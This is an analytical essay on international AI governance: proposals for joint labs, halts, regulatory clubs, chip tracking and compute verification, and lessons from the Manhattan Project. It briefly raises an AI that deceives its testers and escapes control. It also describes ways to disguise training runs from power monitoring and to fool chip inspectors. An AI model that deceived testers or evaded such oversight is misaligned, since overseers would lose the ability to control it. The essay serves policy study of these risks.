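Haydn Belfield's proposal, described in the Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024), divides MAGIC's work between two bodies. An International AI Agency would inspect how countries use compute, and only countries that accepted its inspections could import large numbers of advanced chips. A "CERN for AI" would carry out frontier training runs at one facility and share the models under the agency's supervision. This division has a clear advantage over Miotti's design, in which the body that wants to train larger models also decides how large a model is too dangerous for others to train.

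In his longer paper, Belfield replaces the world laboratory with a partnership between the United States, its allies and AI companies. It would begin with a pilot project, grow if that went well, then absorb the remaining frontier projects, and finally seek agreements with adversaries. He would add national licensing rules and a treaty on chips, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. This plan is easier to start than MAGIC because it doesn't need China's consent at first, but for the same reason it would not become a world monopoly for many years.

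*A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan, proposes that countries first ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, for about 20 years. They would also ban systems that could lead to it, such as AI that substantially improves other AI or that can escape human control. In later phases they would build international oversight and the research capacity to develop safe systems. The ban applies to what a system can do, so it would still cover a dangerous model trained with little computing power. However, a regulator may not discover what a model can do until after training, whereas it can count the operations in a training run before the run starts.

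A more recent proposal, for "multi-sovereign deterrence", would move most frontier compute, including the chips that run models for users, into a few secure sites under an international organisation. Only the organisation could develop the most advanced AI, and it would monitor how members used that AI. Members could still stop the organisation. A minority of them, perhaps 30%, could switch off the chips remotely. As a last resort, a state could destroy a site with missiles, and the sites would be far from cities so that a strike would not kill many people.

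To bring about this arrangement, countries such as France and Britain would warn that they might act against anyone who developed advanced AI outside a joint framework. They would start with trade restrictions and could go as far as missile strikes. The proposal's author is unsure, with good reason, whether the approach would do more good than harm. A French threat to bomb American data centres would be hard to believe, and if Washington did believe it, the threat could start the kind of conflict the plan is meant to prevent.

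### Four premises

The argument for a monopoly has four premises:

1. Advanced AI is too dangerous to leave to competing developers.
2. Governments can't enforce safety rules on many developers.
3. Governments can enforce a monopoly.
4. The monopolist will build safely.

Expert opinion gives the claim about danger some support. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences. In the survey, 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. These estimates are guesses, but they are high enough to take seriously.

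Competition could add to the danger because safer designs may be slower or less capable, leading customers to choose unsafe ones. MacAskill now expects the opposite, that commercial incentives will push companies towards safety. He is probably right about faults that customers notice. If a model deletes a company's files, the company will find another supplier. The market gives much less protection against the kind of failure that MAGIC's supporters fear, which is rare and goes unseen until it is catastrophic.

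The consultants of 1946 thought, like MAGIC's supporters, that rules for many separate operators would fail. But the International Atomic Energy Agency, which the UN's members created in 1957, has relied on inspecting plants that countries own, and few countries have built nuclear weapons since. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single powerful monopoly. But inspection did not prevent an arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union. It has worked better against newcomers than against the leaders, and the leaders are the main concern in AI.

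On the other hand, Belfield estimates that rules for frontier AI would need to cover only five to ten companies. Many steps in making AI chips involve only one to three firms each, whereas 6 to 59 manufacturers make each of the goods that nuclear suppliers control. Three hundred inspectors for one site would cost little compared with a frontier data centre.

Hausenloy and colleagues reply that testing a finished model comes too late, because the model might become dangerous during training. This is a good argument against relying on tests alone, but regulators could also require approval before a training run and monitor the run itself. Miotti would trust them to do this for models between his two thresholds. So the claim that rules can't work is too strong, though rules may well be harder to enforce than a monopoly.

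The "red light" is the best reason to think that a monopoly would be easier to enforce. An inspector who finds an unauthorised training run doesn't have to judge whether the developer took enough care, but still has to find the run. Under the 1946 plan, merely owning a uranium mine would have been a violation. MAGIC would forbid large training runs but leave the chips in private hands. Because the chips that train models also run them for customers, finding a building with 50,000 GPUs wouldn't show that anyone had broken the rules. Hausenloy and colleagues point out that cloud providers already track the size of the jobs they run, but this wouldn't help with a government or company that used its own data centre.

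Multi-sovereign deterrence comes closer to the 1946 plan because it would collect the chips themselves, so a large cluster anywhere else would be evidence of cheating. But each member would give up physical control of machines that its companies, hospitals and armed forces increasingly depend on. Countries that refused to let foreigners own their uranium would surely find this harder to accept.

A monopoly also needs the leading powers to join. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone stopped frontier development, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but couldn't restrain others, the next developer might need a couple of years. The two countries would therefore have to agree first and then bring in almost everyone else.

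### Is the exemption safe?

Even an enforceable monopoly would be a mistake if the consortium built something it couldn't control. Critics of MAGIC think exempting it from the training cap contradicts the reason for the cap. Governments would cap training because nobody, including an international laboratory, knows how to build more powerful models safely. If the cap is low enough that models somewhat above it are safe, countries will want to exceed it for their own important projects, and if models above it are dangerous, MAGIC shouldn't build them either.

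This objection is strongest where the danger comes from the model itself. A system that could deceive its testers and escape their control might do so wherever it was built. Other risks do depend on who holds the model. A model that can help design a virus is much less dangerous on an isolated network, used only by vetted staff, than on a public website. MAGIC could also take five years over a step that competing companies would take in six months. The extra time would help if it were enough to solve the problem of control, but safety researchers can't yet tell whether it would be. The exemption therefore reduces the risks of misuse and haste more than the risk of losing control. It also creates a new risk that those who govern the laboratory will abuse its power.

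Critics add that an absolute ban would be easier to defend politically, because people might accept that nobody may build a certain kind of machine but would resent being told that only someone else may. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty suggests otherwise. It allowed five countries to keep their nuclear weapons, and almost every other country still joined, partly in return for help with civilian nuclear energy. MAGIC offers a similar bargain by promising to share its benefits.

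### A treaty under which nobody builds

Scher and colleagues at MIRI reach the critics' conclusion and propose a halt that exempts no laboratory. Their treaty would prohibit all training runs above 10^24 operations, the same number as Miotti's cap, and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Post-training would have a separate limit of 10^23. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be in a monitored facility. The United States and China would at first govern the treaty together, by unanimous decision. Members could use sanctions against a state that tried to build superintelligence and, in an extreme case, cyberattacks or military force.

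People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build specialised ones. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the halt would give up many benefits of more advanced AI, end the American lead, and create surveillance powers that governments could abuse. They think a race to superintelligence would be worse in all the ways that matter most, including the concentration of power.

A halt has two advantages over MAGIC. There would be no new frontier model for spies to steal, and neither the United States nor China would have to worry that the other controlled the joint laboratory. MAGIC offers more to the countries that join, because it would produce new medicines and perhaps, one day, powerful AI that they could share. A government that fears superintelligence enough may agree to a halt without such a reward, but most governments are not yet that afraid.

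The two plans also differ on how the restrictions could end. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting them once alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems reliably pursue what people intend, has been solving its problems for years and experts agree on its methods. They also list a globally monitored AI development project as a possible condition. Their halt could thus lead to something like MAGIC, but only after the safety work was done, whereas MAGIC would do that work by building AI systems.

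The better order depends on how much researchers can learn from weaker models. If the difficult failures appear only in systems more capable than today's, decades of work under the halt might not reveal them. Nobody could be sure that a solution worked until someone had built such a system, and that first attempt might cause the disaster. MAGIC would make the attempt sooner and with less preparation, but it could work up to it in smaller steps.

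The consultants of 1946 would have had another worry about a halt, because they thought a controlling agency that did no research itself would soon fail to recognise new dangers. Scher and colleagues partly address this by letting the treaty's technical body test new models in secret so that it can update the limits.

### Falling training costs

Both plans depend on a compute limit, and any fixed limit becomes weaker as developers find more efficient methods. According to Scher and colleagues, the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, training a model as capable as GPT-4 would have taken fewer than 10^24 operations by the end of 2025. If governments had adopted Miotti's cap in 2023 and never changed it, any company could now legally train a model at the level where MAGIC was supposed to begin its research.

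The table shows the same trend for a model that takes 10^24 operations to train when a treaty begins. The last column gives the training time on 16 H100s, each performing 400 trillion useful operations per second. This is the largest cluster that Scher and colleagues' treaty would allow outside monitored facilities.

| Years after the start | Operations for the same capability | Time on 16 chips |
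|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 5 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 20 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 29 weeks |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 67 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 22 days |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^21 | 7 days |

A well-funded university laboratory owns a cluster of about this size. It would be useless for evading the cap at first, but within four years it could evade it in three weeks. The threefold rate may also be too low, because better post-training could improve models by about another factor of three each year, which would shorten the four years to about two. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the necessary operations by a factor of 7.2 on its own.

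Atomic energy never came to run on materials as common as clay or iron, but AI is moving toward needing only widely available hardware. Belfield acknowledges that his proposed institutions would be much less attractive if algorithms improved significantly, or if developers learned to spread training runs across many sites. Hausenloy and colleagues would have MAGIC lower its threshold over time. To keep up with a threefold yearly fall in the compute needed for a given capability, it would have to divide the limit by about 240 in five years. Each reduction would bring more universities and small companies under the ban, and eventually the limit would cover ordinary computers.

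MAGIC's own research could make this worse. MAGIC might try to get the same capability from smaller models, which would be easier to understand. Hausenloy and colleagues warn that if these methods spread beyond MAGIC, others could use them to make the largest models far more capable. They therefore propose that MAGIC vet its research before sharing it, even with scientists from member countries.

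Scher and colleagues would instead forbid research that makes general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train. They think this is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. But AI agents, such as OpenAI's, can now do some of this research. Scher and colleagues accept that once AI can substantially automate AI development, limits on training will no longer be enough, and governments would also have to control what people do with existing models.

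## A club that regulates developers instead of building

A regulatory club leaves AI development to companies and focuses on regulating them. Its members don't need to build their own laboratory, recruit researchers from California or agree on who owns the models.

In the strongest version, members write common safety standards into their own laws. Any company planning a very large training run needs a licence from its government, which also tests the model before release. Data-centre owners report how many advanced chips they have and which customers use the most compute, and the club's inspectors can check these reports. A country that stays out or breaks the rules can't import advanced chips, and its companies can't sell AI in the member states.

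Suppose a Canadian company wants to train a model with 10^26 operations. It tells the Canadian regulator which chips it will use, how long the run will take and how it will test the model for dangerous abilities. The regulator might make the company pause the run halfway and repeat the tests. If Canada favored a national company by approving a model that failed the tests, the other members could keep the model off their markets. If Canada did this repeatedly, they could stop selling chips to Canada.

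### Chips for Peace

O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) proposes such a club, led by the United States and its democratic allies. O'Keefe, who used to work at OpenAI, took the name from President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech. Members would commit to safety regulation, benefit-sharing and non-proliferation.

The safety rules would cover only risks of global catastrophe. Regulators would test frontier models for specific dangerous capabilities before release. Common rules would determine whether and how a company could release a model that had any of these capabilities, while each country could treat other models as it liked. Regulators would find frontier developers by monitoring the largest users of cloud computing, so most AI companies would never have to deal with the regulators.

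Under benefit-sharing, the countries that gain most from AI would help other members, especially poorer ones. They could offer cheap access to models, help adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity, or cash. O'Keefe wants the recipients to shape these terms from the start. He also warns that a country could accept chips or model weights, leave the club and keep them. Remote access avoids this problem, but it puts the recipient in the dependent position that EFAI's founders want to escape.

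The third commitment is to keep high-risk systems away from non-members. Members would protect model weights against theft. They would also coordinate their export controls, as the United States and its allies did during the Cold War. The controls could eventually cover large amounts of cloud computing as well as chips. More speculatively, manufacturers could build restrictions into the chips they export.

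O'Keefe doesn't expect states to let an international body regulate their companies directly. A central organisation would publish standards and each member would write them into its own law, as countries already do with international recommendations on money laundering. The organisation's experts would inspect members, members would review one another, and the most powerful members would use intelligence and diplomacy against those that fell short. The final penalty is expulsion, which would cut a country off from frontier hardware and software.

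That is a serious threat to most countries, because the United States and its allies contribute more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain. But it hardly works against the United States, whose companies design the leading chips and train the leading models. The other members could restrict American companies in their own markets or withhold lithography machines, but they could not plausibly expel the country the club most needs. A joint project that needs American companies has the same weakness. The United States would at least have to concede less to join the club, since it would have to regulate its companies but not share control of their models.

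O'Keefe points out other weaknesses. The scheme works best if private companies do most frontier development and governments regulate them in good faith. Governments may instead regulate national champions leniently, or build AI for their own security purposes. They would find it harder to regulate themselves than a company. If China builds an independent chip industry, the club will have to admit China or lose much of its leverage.

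### Accounting for the chips

Inspectors would have to establish that members have declared all their advanced chips, that nobody is running a secret data centre, and that the declared chips do only what their owners claim. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the problem in much the same way.

New chips are the easiest to follow. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced AI chips, and only three firms make the fast memory these chips need, so inspectors could register each chip at the factory and track it to a data centre. Chips already sold are harder to trace. Of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them and attributes another 1.1 million to China, which leaves about 3.4 million with smaller or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would reduce the number of unexplained chips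 to around a million.

A sales record identifies the buyer but doesn't prove where the chips are now. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) covers checks the United States could introduce within about a year. Avellar and Grunewald think shipping documents are of little use on their own, because smugglers can forge them and chips often pass through small resellers. Visits to data centres work much better, but a determined owner can still fool inspectors. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the scheme involved showing inspectors non-working replicas of the missing servers, with labels and serial numbers, while one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm.

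Inspectors could also pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to an embassy. If the owner has sold a tenth of its chips, inspectors who request 30 have a 96% chance of picking at least one missing chip (1 − 0.9^30). If only one chip in a hundred is missing, they need about 300 requests for a 95% chance. They would also need a central register of serial numbers and owners, which someone would have to set up first.

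A trusted server can help verify a chip's location by sending it a message that only that chip can answer and timing the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 5 milliseconds from a server in Singapore means the chip is at most 500 kilometres away and can't be in China. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the servers would cost at most $12.5 million a year. Nvidia is developing a version of this method, and in March 2026 a US House committee unanimously approved a bill to require location checks on exported chips. The method misses chips that are in transit or in a warehouse, and anyone who takes over the servers can fake the results.

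### Finding hidden data centres

Checks on known chips and buildings are not enough. The International Atomic Energy Agency once relied heavily on visits to nuclear facilities, which is partly why it missed Iraq's secret weapons programme in the late 1980s. The agency now uses a much wider range of information about each country.

Large data centres are hard to hide because they need so much cooling. A site with 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts, and its cooling towers or chillers look out of place on a building that size. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which software found every data centre above 10 megawatts in a sample of satellite images and none of the smaller ones. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips resembles a hospital's or a hotel's, and a data centre with 100 chips fits inside a 12-metre container.

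Electricity records have the same limit. Inspectors can search them for customers whose demand is high and steady day and night. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at 335 to 1,325, few enough to check one by one. But millions of ordinary businesses use as much power as 100 chips, and a site with its own generators might not appear in the records.

How much these gaps matter depends on the size of the training runs the club wants to detect. The table shows how long a hidden site would need to complete training runs of three sizes, assuming each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations per second.

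| Hidden chips | Visibility from outside | 10^24 operations | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Difficult to conceal | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |
| 10,000 | Usually visible | 3 days | 29 days | 9.5 months |
| 1,000 | Resembles a hospital or hotel | 29 days | 9.5 months | 8 years |
| 100 | Fits in a container | 9.5 months | 8 years | 79 years |

A club that licenses only training runs above 10^26 operations can tolerate missing a site with 1,000 chips, because that site would need eight years to complete such a run. Under the limit of 10^24 in Scher and colleagues' proposed treaty, the same site could complete a forbidden run in a month. Rules that cover only frontier runs are therefore much easier to verify than a halt, though this advantage shrinks as training becomes more efficient.

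Visibility also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out secret data centres of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, the largest of which could finish a run of 10^26 operations in a month. Finding sites hidden by a determined government would require spies and whistleblowers as well as satellites.

### Checking what the chips do

The owner of a declared data centre can cheat by training a model on chips that are supposed to serve customers. A power meter can often reveal this because chips used for training repeat a cycle about once a second, calculating at high power and then exchanging results at lower power. Serving customers' requests produces no such regular cycle.

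Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter on a data centre's power supply that takes at least two readings a second. From five minutes of readings, their method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. They then tried eight ways of hiding a run. The most effective was to vary the amount of work in each cycle enough to blur the rhythm of the power use, which hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute periods. Over a full day, the method still detected at least 87% of these runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In small-scale training, this disguise also required roughly two to nearly four times as much compute for the same result.

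These results are promising, but they come from artificial data, and other work with a regular cycle can cause false alarms. The method may also do worse on reinforcement learning, a large part of post-training, because the model spends much of its time producing answers, as it does when serving customers. Detecting a run also doesn't reveal its size. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that power readings alone constrain the total amount of computing only weakly, and that giving inspectors more access tightens the constraint.

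*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification. Chips could keep a secure record of what they run, which would give the clearest view, but only if both sides trusted the chips' makers and security features. Separate devices could intercept the data passing between chips. Inspectors could also combine readings from power meters and other sensors with checks of a developer's record of a training run, repeating randomly chosen parts on a computer that both sides trust and comparing the results. If the declared jobs are genuine and account for all the computing the site could have done, it had no capacity left for a secret job.

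The other three layers are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. States could use these with little preparation, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats will be able to get around the chip and sensor layers until research advances substantially. They think that states could eventually be confident in verification, but that much of the equipment doesn't exist yet or hasn't faced a serious attack.

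Monitoring the buildings is easier. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) think states could, within two years, jointly track what goes in and out of data centres. They cite the START nuclear arms treaty as a precedent. When inspectors can't tell what the chips are doing, Scher and colleagues would have the owner switch them off and let inspectors confirm that they stay off. This is crude and costly, but it needs no new technology. Allies would probably never accept it from one another, though it may be one of the few checks the United States and China would trust.

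Even perfect verification would show only that developers had followed the club's rules. If the club set the wrong tests, inspectors who applied them correctly would still certify dangerous models.

### What governments have agreed

In September 2026 the leaders of Norway and Finland, with other governments and the European Commission, published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It calls on companies to accept mandatory testing and independent evaluation before they release models, and on governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also calls on UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models reach certain capabilities. According to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026), 21 countries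 had signed by 22 September, but the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not.

The statement calls for mandatory testing but is not binding, so companies can ignore the call unless a government passes a law. The proposed institution sounds most like a regulatory club, and the signatories ask only that states explore it.

On 9 November, nine countries, including Britain, France and Japan, signed a more specific text with nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) commits them to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publishing non-sensitive results in a standard format. Developers promise to disclose known risks and to have a way of shutting down their models, even during training and internal use. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. The companies'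 signatures are useful because the US government didn't sign. But the declaration has no deadlines, inspectors or penalties, and its promise to comply strictly with standards that national authorities have set or recognised adds little in countries that have none.

Britain wants to go further during its presidency of the G20 in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published on 30 November, proposes a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails:

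- AI does what people want, and they can notice when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The Compact is still only a goal. The AI Security Institute will publish details of possible standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The G20 could adopt them, but its declarations are not legally binding. Britain also wants international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), so the Compact might not bind British developers either. In the same announcement, Britain promised a cybersecurity law that would bind companies, with a 24-hour deadline for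 reporting serious attacks and tougher fines. That law would cover the security of data centres, but not what AI models can do.

Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the British effort needs the United States and China. Both belong to the G20, so it is a better place to persuade them than a meeting of allies, but both can also weaken the text.

The European Union comes closest to having a working club. Its AI Act, passed in 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. A company that breaks the rules risks being fined and losing access to the European market. But the EU has little power over a model that an American company uses only inside its own laboratories. The EU also has no control over chips. The United States does, but its framework for developers is voluntary.

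### Combining a club with joint work

A club could run a joint safety laboratory without becoming a developer. The laboratory would keep the inspectors' knowledge up to date, which the consultants of 1946 thought essential, and it would have no product to protect because it would train no frontier models. Verification would be a sensible first project. Baker and colleagues list the missing equipment, such as tamper-proof enclosures for servers and small computing clusters that rival states can jointly secure, and they recommend paying experts to attack the designs. All members need these tools and are more likely to trust a device they helped design. Britain has already offered other countries the expertise of its AI Security Institute.

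Other designs, such as Belfield's, pair a regulator with a joint-development consortium. The regulator deals with careless companies outside the consortium, which the consortium can't influence however carefully it builds its own models. The consortium could supply the benefits that O'Keefe wants members to share, without depending on the goodwill of American companies, as long as its model was good enough for people to want it.

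The consortium itself also needs supervision. Governments that have spent billions on a model will be reluctant to stop its release. O'Keefe has the same worry about states regulating their own AI. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until 1974, when Congress split the two jobs after years of criticism that promotion was weakening safety. A separate staff and budget would help an AI regulator. Giving board seats to countries outside the consortium would help more, since they share the risks of a bad model but not the income.

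EFAI will show whether Europe can keep the roles of regulator and developer separate. Its seven founding states all belong to the EU, so the AI Act will apply to EFAI's models, except those it develops solely for scientific research. The European Commission, which enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models, helped launch the laboratory.

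## A secret joint programme on the model of the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project was a joint effort by the United States, Britain and Canada, but proposals for a "Manhattan Project for AI" mostly leave allies out. The original project is still the best evidence of how allies fare in a secret programme, because Britain helped to start it, secured written rights in it, and lost most of them within a year of the war's end.

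### The Quebec Agreement

Britain began with a lead, since its bomb project, code-named Tube Alloys, dates from 1941 and the Manhattan Project from 1942, according to the International Churchill Society (2023). When President Roosevelt suggested a joint effort in October 1941, the British hesitated. By the summer of 1942 the Americans were overtaking them, and Sir John Anderson, the minister responsible, warned Prime Minister Churchill that Britain's early work was a "dwindling asset". The Americans stopped sharing most of their results at the start of 1943, so Churchill had to negotiate for renewed cooperation from a much weaker position.

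Churchill and Roosevelt signed the *Quebec Agreement* on 19 August 1943. The two governments promised never to use the bomb against each other, to use it against anyone else only with the other's consent, and to tell third parties about it only if both agreed. Because the United States was paying most of the cost, Britain let the President decide its share of any postwar commercial benefits.

A Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and one Canadian agreed on the programme of work and allocated scarce materials. Its members and their immediate advisers could know everything. Scientists working on the same part of the problem could exchange ideas freely. The committee had to approve each exchange of information about the large plants that made uranium and plutonium for the bombs. An AI consortium could copy these tiers of access by showing ministers all the test results,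 letting researchers see the methods in their own field, and keeping the weights at one or two sites. Britain's experience suggests that members should examine the most restricted tier closely, since it contained the knowledge Britain most needed when it later wanted its own plants.

Canada did not sign the Quebec Agreement. A letter in the Churchill Archives Centre (1943) shows that Churchill sent a copy to Canada's prime minister, Mackenzie King, the day it was signed and told him that Roosevelt had accepted C. D. Howe as Canada's representative on the Combined Policy Committee. Canada mined and refined uranium for the project and hosted a British-Canadian laboratory in Montreal. In return it got a seat on the committee but no say over the bomb's use, because the agreement required only British and American consent. A country that supplies lithography machines or memory chips to an American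 AI project might get a similar deal.

Britain used its right of consent once, in July 1945, when its representative agreed to the bombing of Japan. It had no practical way to refuse, since the United States controlled the bombs and the aircraft. MacAskill's treaty would give allies a stronger vote on deploying a model, but they would still have no practical way to block deployment if the United States held the only working copy.

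### Klaus Fuchs

About two dozen scientists from the British mission worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bombs. One of them was Klaus Fuchs, a communist physicist who had fled Nazi Germany and become a British subject. He had been passing secrets to the Soviet Union since 1941. In June 1945 he gave his courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was a close copy. Historians often estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two.

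Britain's security service had old reports of Fuchs's politics but cleared him anyway, and the Americans relied on its assurances instead of investigating him themselves. Each member of a consortium would likewise have to choose between relying on the other members' vetting of their staff, including any mistakes, and repeating the checks itself, which would be slow and mildly insulting to its partners.

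But a purely American project would have leaked as well. Although excluding the British would have deprived the Soviet Union of one of its best sources, at least three other Soviet spies at Los Alamos were American (Theodore Hall, David Greenglass and Oscar Seborer).

### Twelve years without full sharing

Roosevelt and Churchill agreed at Hyde Park in September 1944 that full collaboration would continue after the war unless both countries decided to end it. Roosevelt died the next April, and American officials couldn't find their copy of the agreement, which someone had filed among naval papers. In November 1945 President Truman signed a new promise of "full and effective cooperation" with Britain and Canada.

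According to Arneson's *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a State Department memorandum from the 1950s, Britain then announced that it would build reactors to make plutonium and asked for American help. The Americans worried about putting such plants in a country so exposed to attack. They also argued that a revised agreement would have to be registered with the United Nations, which might upset the talks on international control of atomic energy. Prime Minister Attlee replied that Britain had given up its own wartime work for the joint project and deserved the results. Truman answered that he had meant to share only basic science, not plant designs.

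Congress settled the argument with the Atomic Energy Act of August 1946, which made most sharing illegal. Opinion had hardened while Congress was drafting the law, partly because a Soviet defector in Ottawa had exposed Alan Nunn May, a British physicist at the Montreal laboratory who had given the Soviet Union samples of uranium. Few members of Congress knew about the Quebec Agreement. Britain published it only in 1954, according to the treaty record, UK Parliament's *Articles of agreement governing collaboration between the authorities of the United States* (1943). Senators who learned of it in 1947 were appalled that a foreign government had a veto over the American bomb.

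A president could make the same kind of promise to allies about AI, and Congress could cancel it in the same way. An ally should therefore want its rights set out in a statute or a ratified treaty, but either is hard to obtain for a programme whose existence is secret.

Britain's remaining leverage was uranium ore. Under a temporary arrangement of July 1946, Britain and the United States split new supplies equally, and Britain built up far more than it could use while the American programme ran short. The United States reopened talks in November 1947, and a deal in January 1948 replaced the Quebec Agreement, ending Britain's right of consent and giving the Americans most of the ore. In return, Britain got exchanges of information in nine areas, but the United States shared less than the British wanted, which Arneson blames on the 1946 law. The Netherlands would be in a better position with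 its lithography machines, because it can keep making new ones, but it could also end up trading a physical supply for a promise about information.

Talks on closer cooperation began in 1949 but collapsed when Fuchs confessed in January 1950. Britain tested its own atomic bomb in October 1952, helped by what its scientists remembered from Los Alamos, and a hydrogen bomb in 1957. The next year Congress allowed the sharing of weapon designs with allies that had already made substantial progress alone, and the two countries signed a defence agreement in July 1958. So the United States resumed sharing its secrets once Britain had shown it could build the weapons without them. This supports the argument of Abecassis and colleagues that building and bargaining reinforce each other, though Britain first paid for its own programme for more than a decade.

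### American proposals for AI

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. It defined AGI as systems that match people across all mental domains and surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, a stricter definition than MacAskill's. Congress would fund multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Secretary of Defense would give their orders the highest priority for scarce supplies. The recommendation doesn't mention allies or secrecy, so "Manhattan" seems to refer to money and urgency. The journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out at the time that the Commission offered little evidence that China was racing to build AGI.

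President Trump also invoked the Manhattan Project when he launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. Under the order, the Department of Energy is to connect its supercomputers, scientific data and laboratories into one platform, train scientific models on it, and use AI agents to plan and run experiments in fields including fusion, critical materials and biotechnology. The order doesn't set AGI as a goal, take over any company's models or provide new money. Officials are to look for opportunities for scientific collaboration abroad, but a foreign laboratory that joined an experiment would have no say in how the platform developed. Genesis resembles the laboratory for public goods that some people call a "CERN for AI" more than it resembles the Manhattan Project.

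*Situational Awareness* (2024), by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, gave allies the largest role. He predicted that the US government would take charge of building superintelligence before the end of the decade, and he wanted it to form a close alliance of democracies modelled on the Quebec Agreement. Britain would contribute London-based Google DeepMind, and Japan and South Korea would contribute their part of the chip supply chain. He hoped that allies would also act as a check on how the United States used the technology. The history of the Quebec Agreement gives little reason to expect this, since Britain held its veto for less than five years and never used it to stop anything.

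The United States already has some of the control that a secret project would give it. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows them down. The administration has rejected or pulled back several models. No ally is known to have a part in these decisions.

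### Sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025), argues that rivals would not let a Manhattan Project for AI succeed. A government that sees a rival close to superintelligence expects to lose either way, because the rival could use the system to dominate everyone else, or could lose control of it and perhaps cause a catastrophe for all. The threatened government would therefore try to stop the project, first by spying and by sabotaging training runs with cyberattacks, and in the extreme by bombing data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think a large government project would be impossible to hide and would provoke such attacks.

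The argument depends on a rival knowing when to act. Satellites can find a site with 100,000 chips, but they can't show whether the next training run there will produce superintelligence or a slightly better coding assistant. Three researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, raised related doubts in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). Nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an obvious attack, but a government would have to sabotage an AI project before it crossed a threshold that nobody can locate. A nervous government might therefore strike far too early and a cautious one too late.

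An attack might also achieve little. The victim could restore the weights from a backup and rent other chips. Some historians think Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981 made Iraq's nuclear effort larger and more secret. A threat to launch missiles at American soil is also hard to believe, because doing so would risk war with a nuclear power.

Cyberattacks are more plausible because an attacker can deny them and they don't have to be timed to the decisive moment. A rival that corrupted a few training runs a year could slow a project without knowing how close it was to succeeding. Hendrycks and colleagues are probably right that a secret national project would face constant sabotage of this kind, but their case that the sabotage would stop it is weaker.

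The Soviet Union knew about the Manhattan Project while it was under way and chose to copy it. A rival that can use what it steals gains more from theft than from sabotage, and stolen model weights can be used immediately. A project therefore needs excellent security to keep its models from being stolen, but that security leaves sabotage as its rivals' main option.

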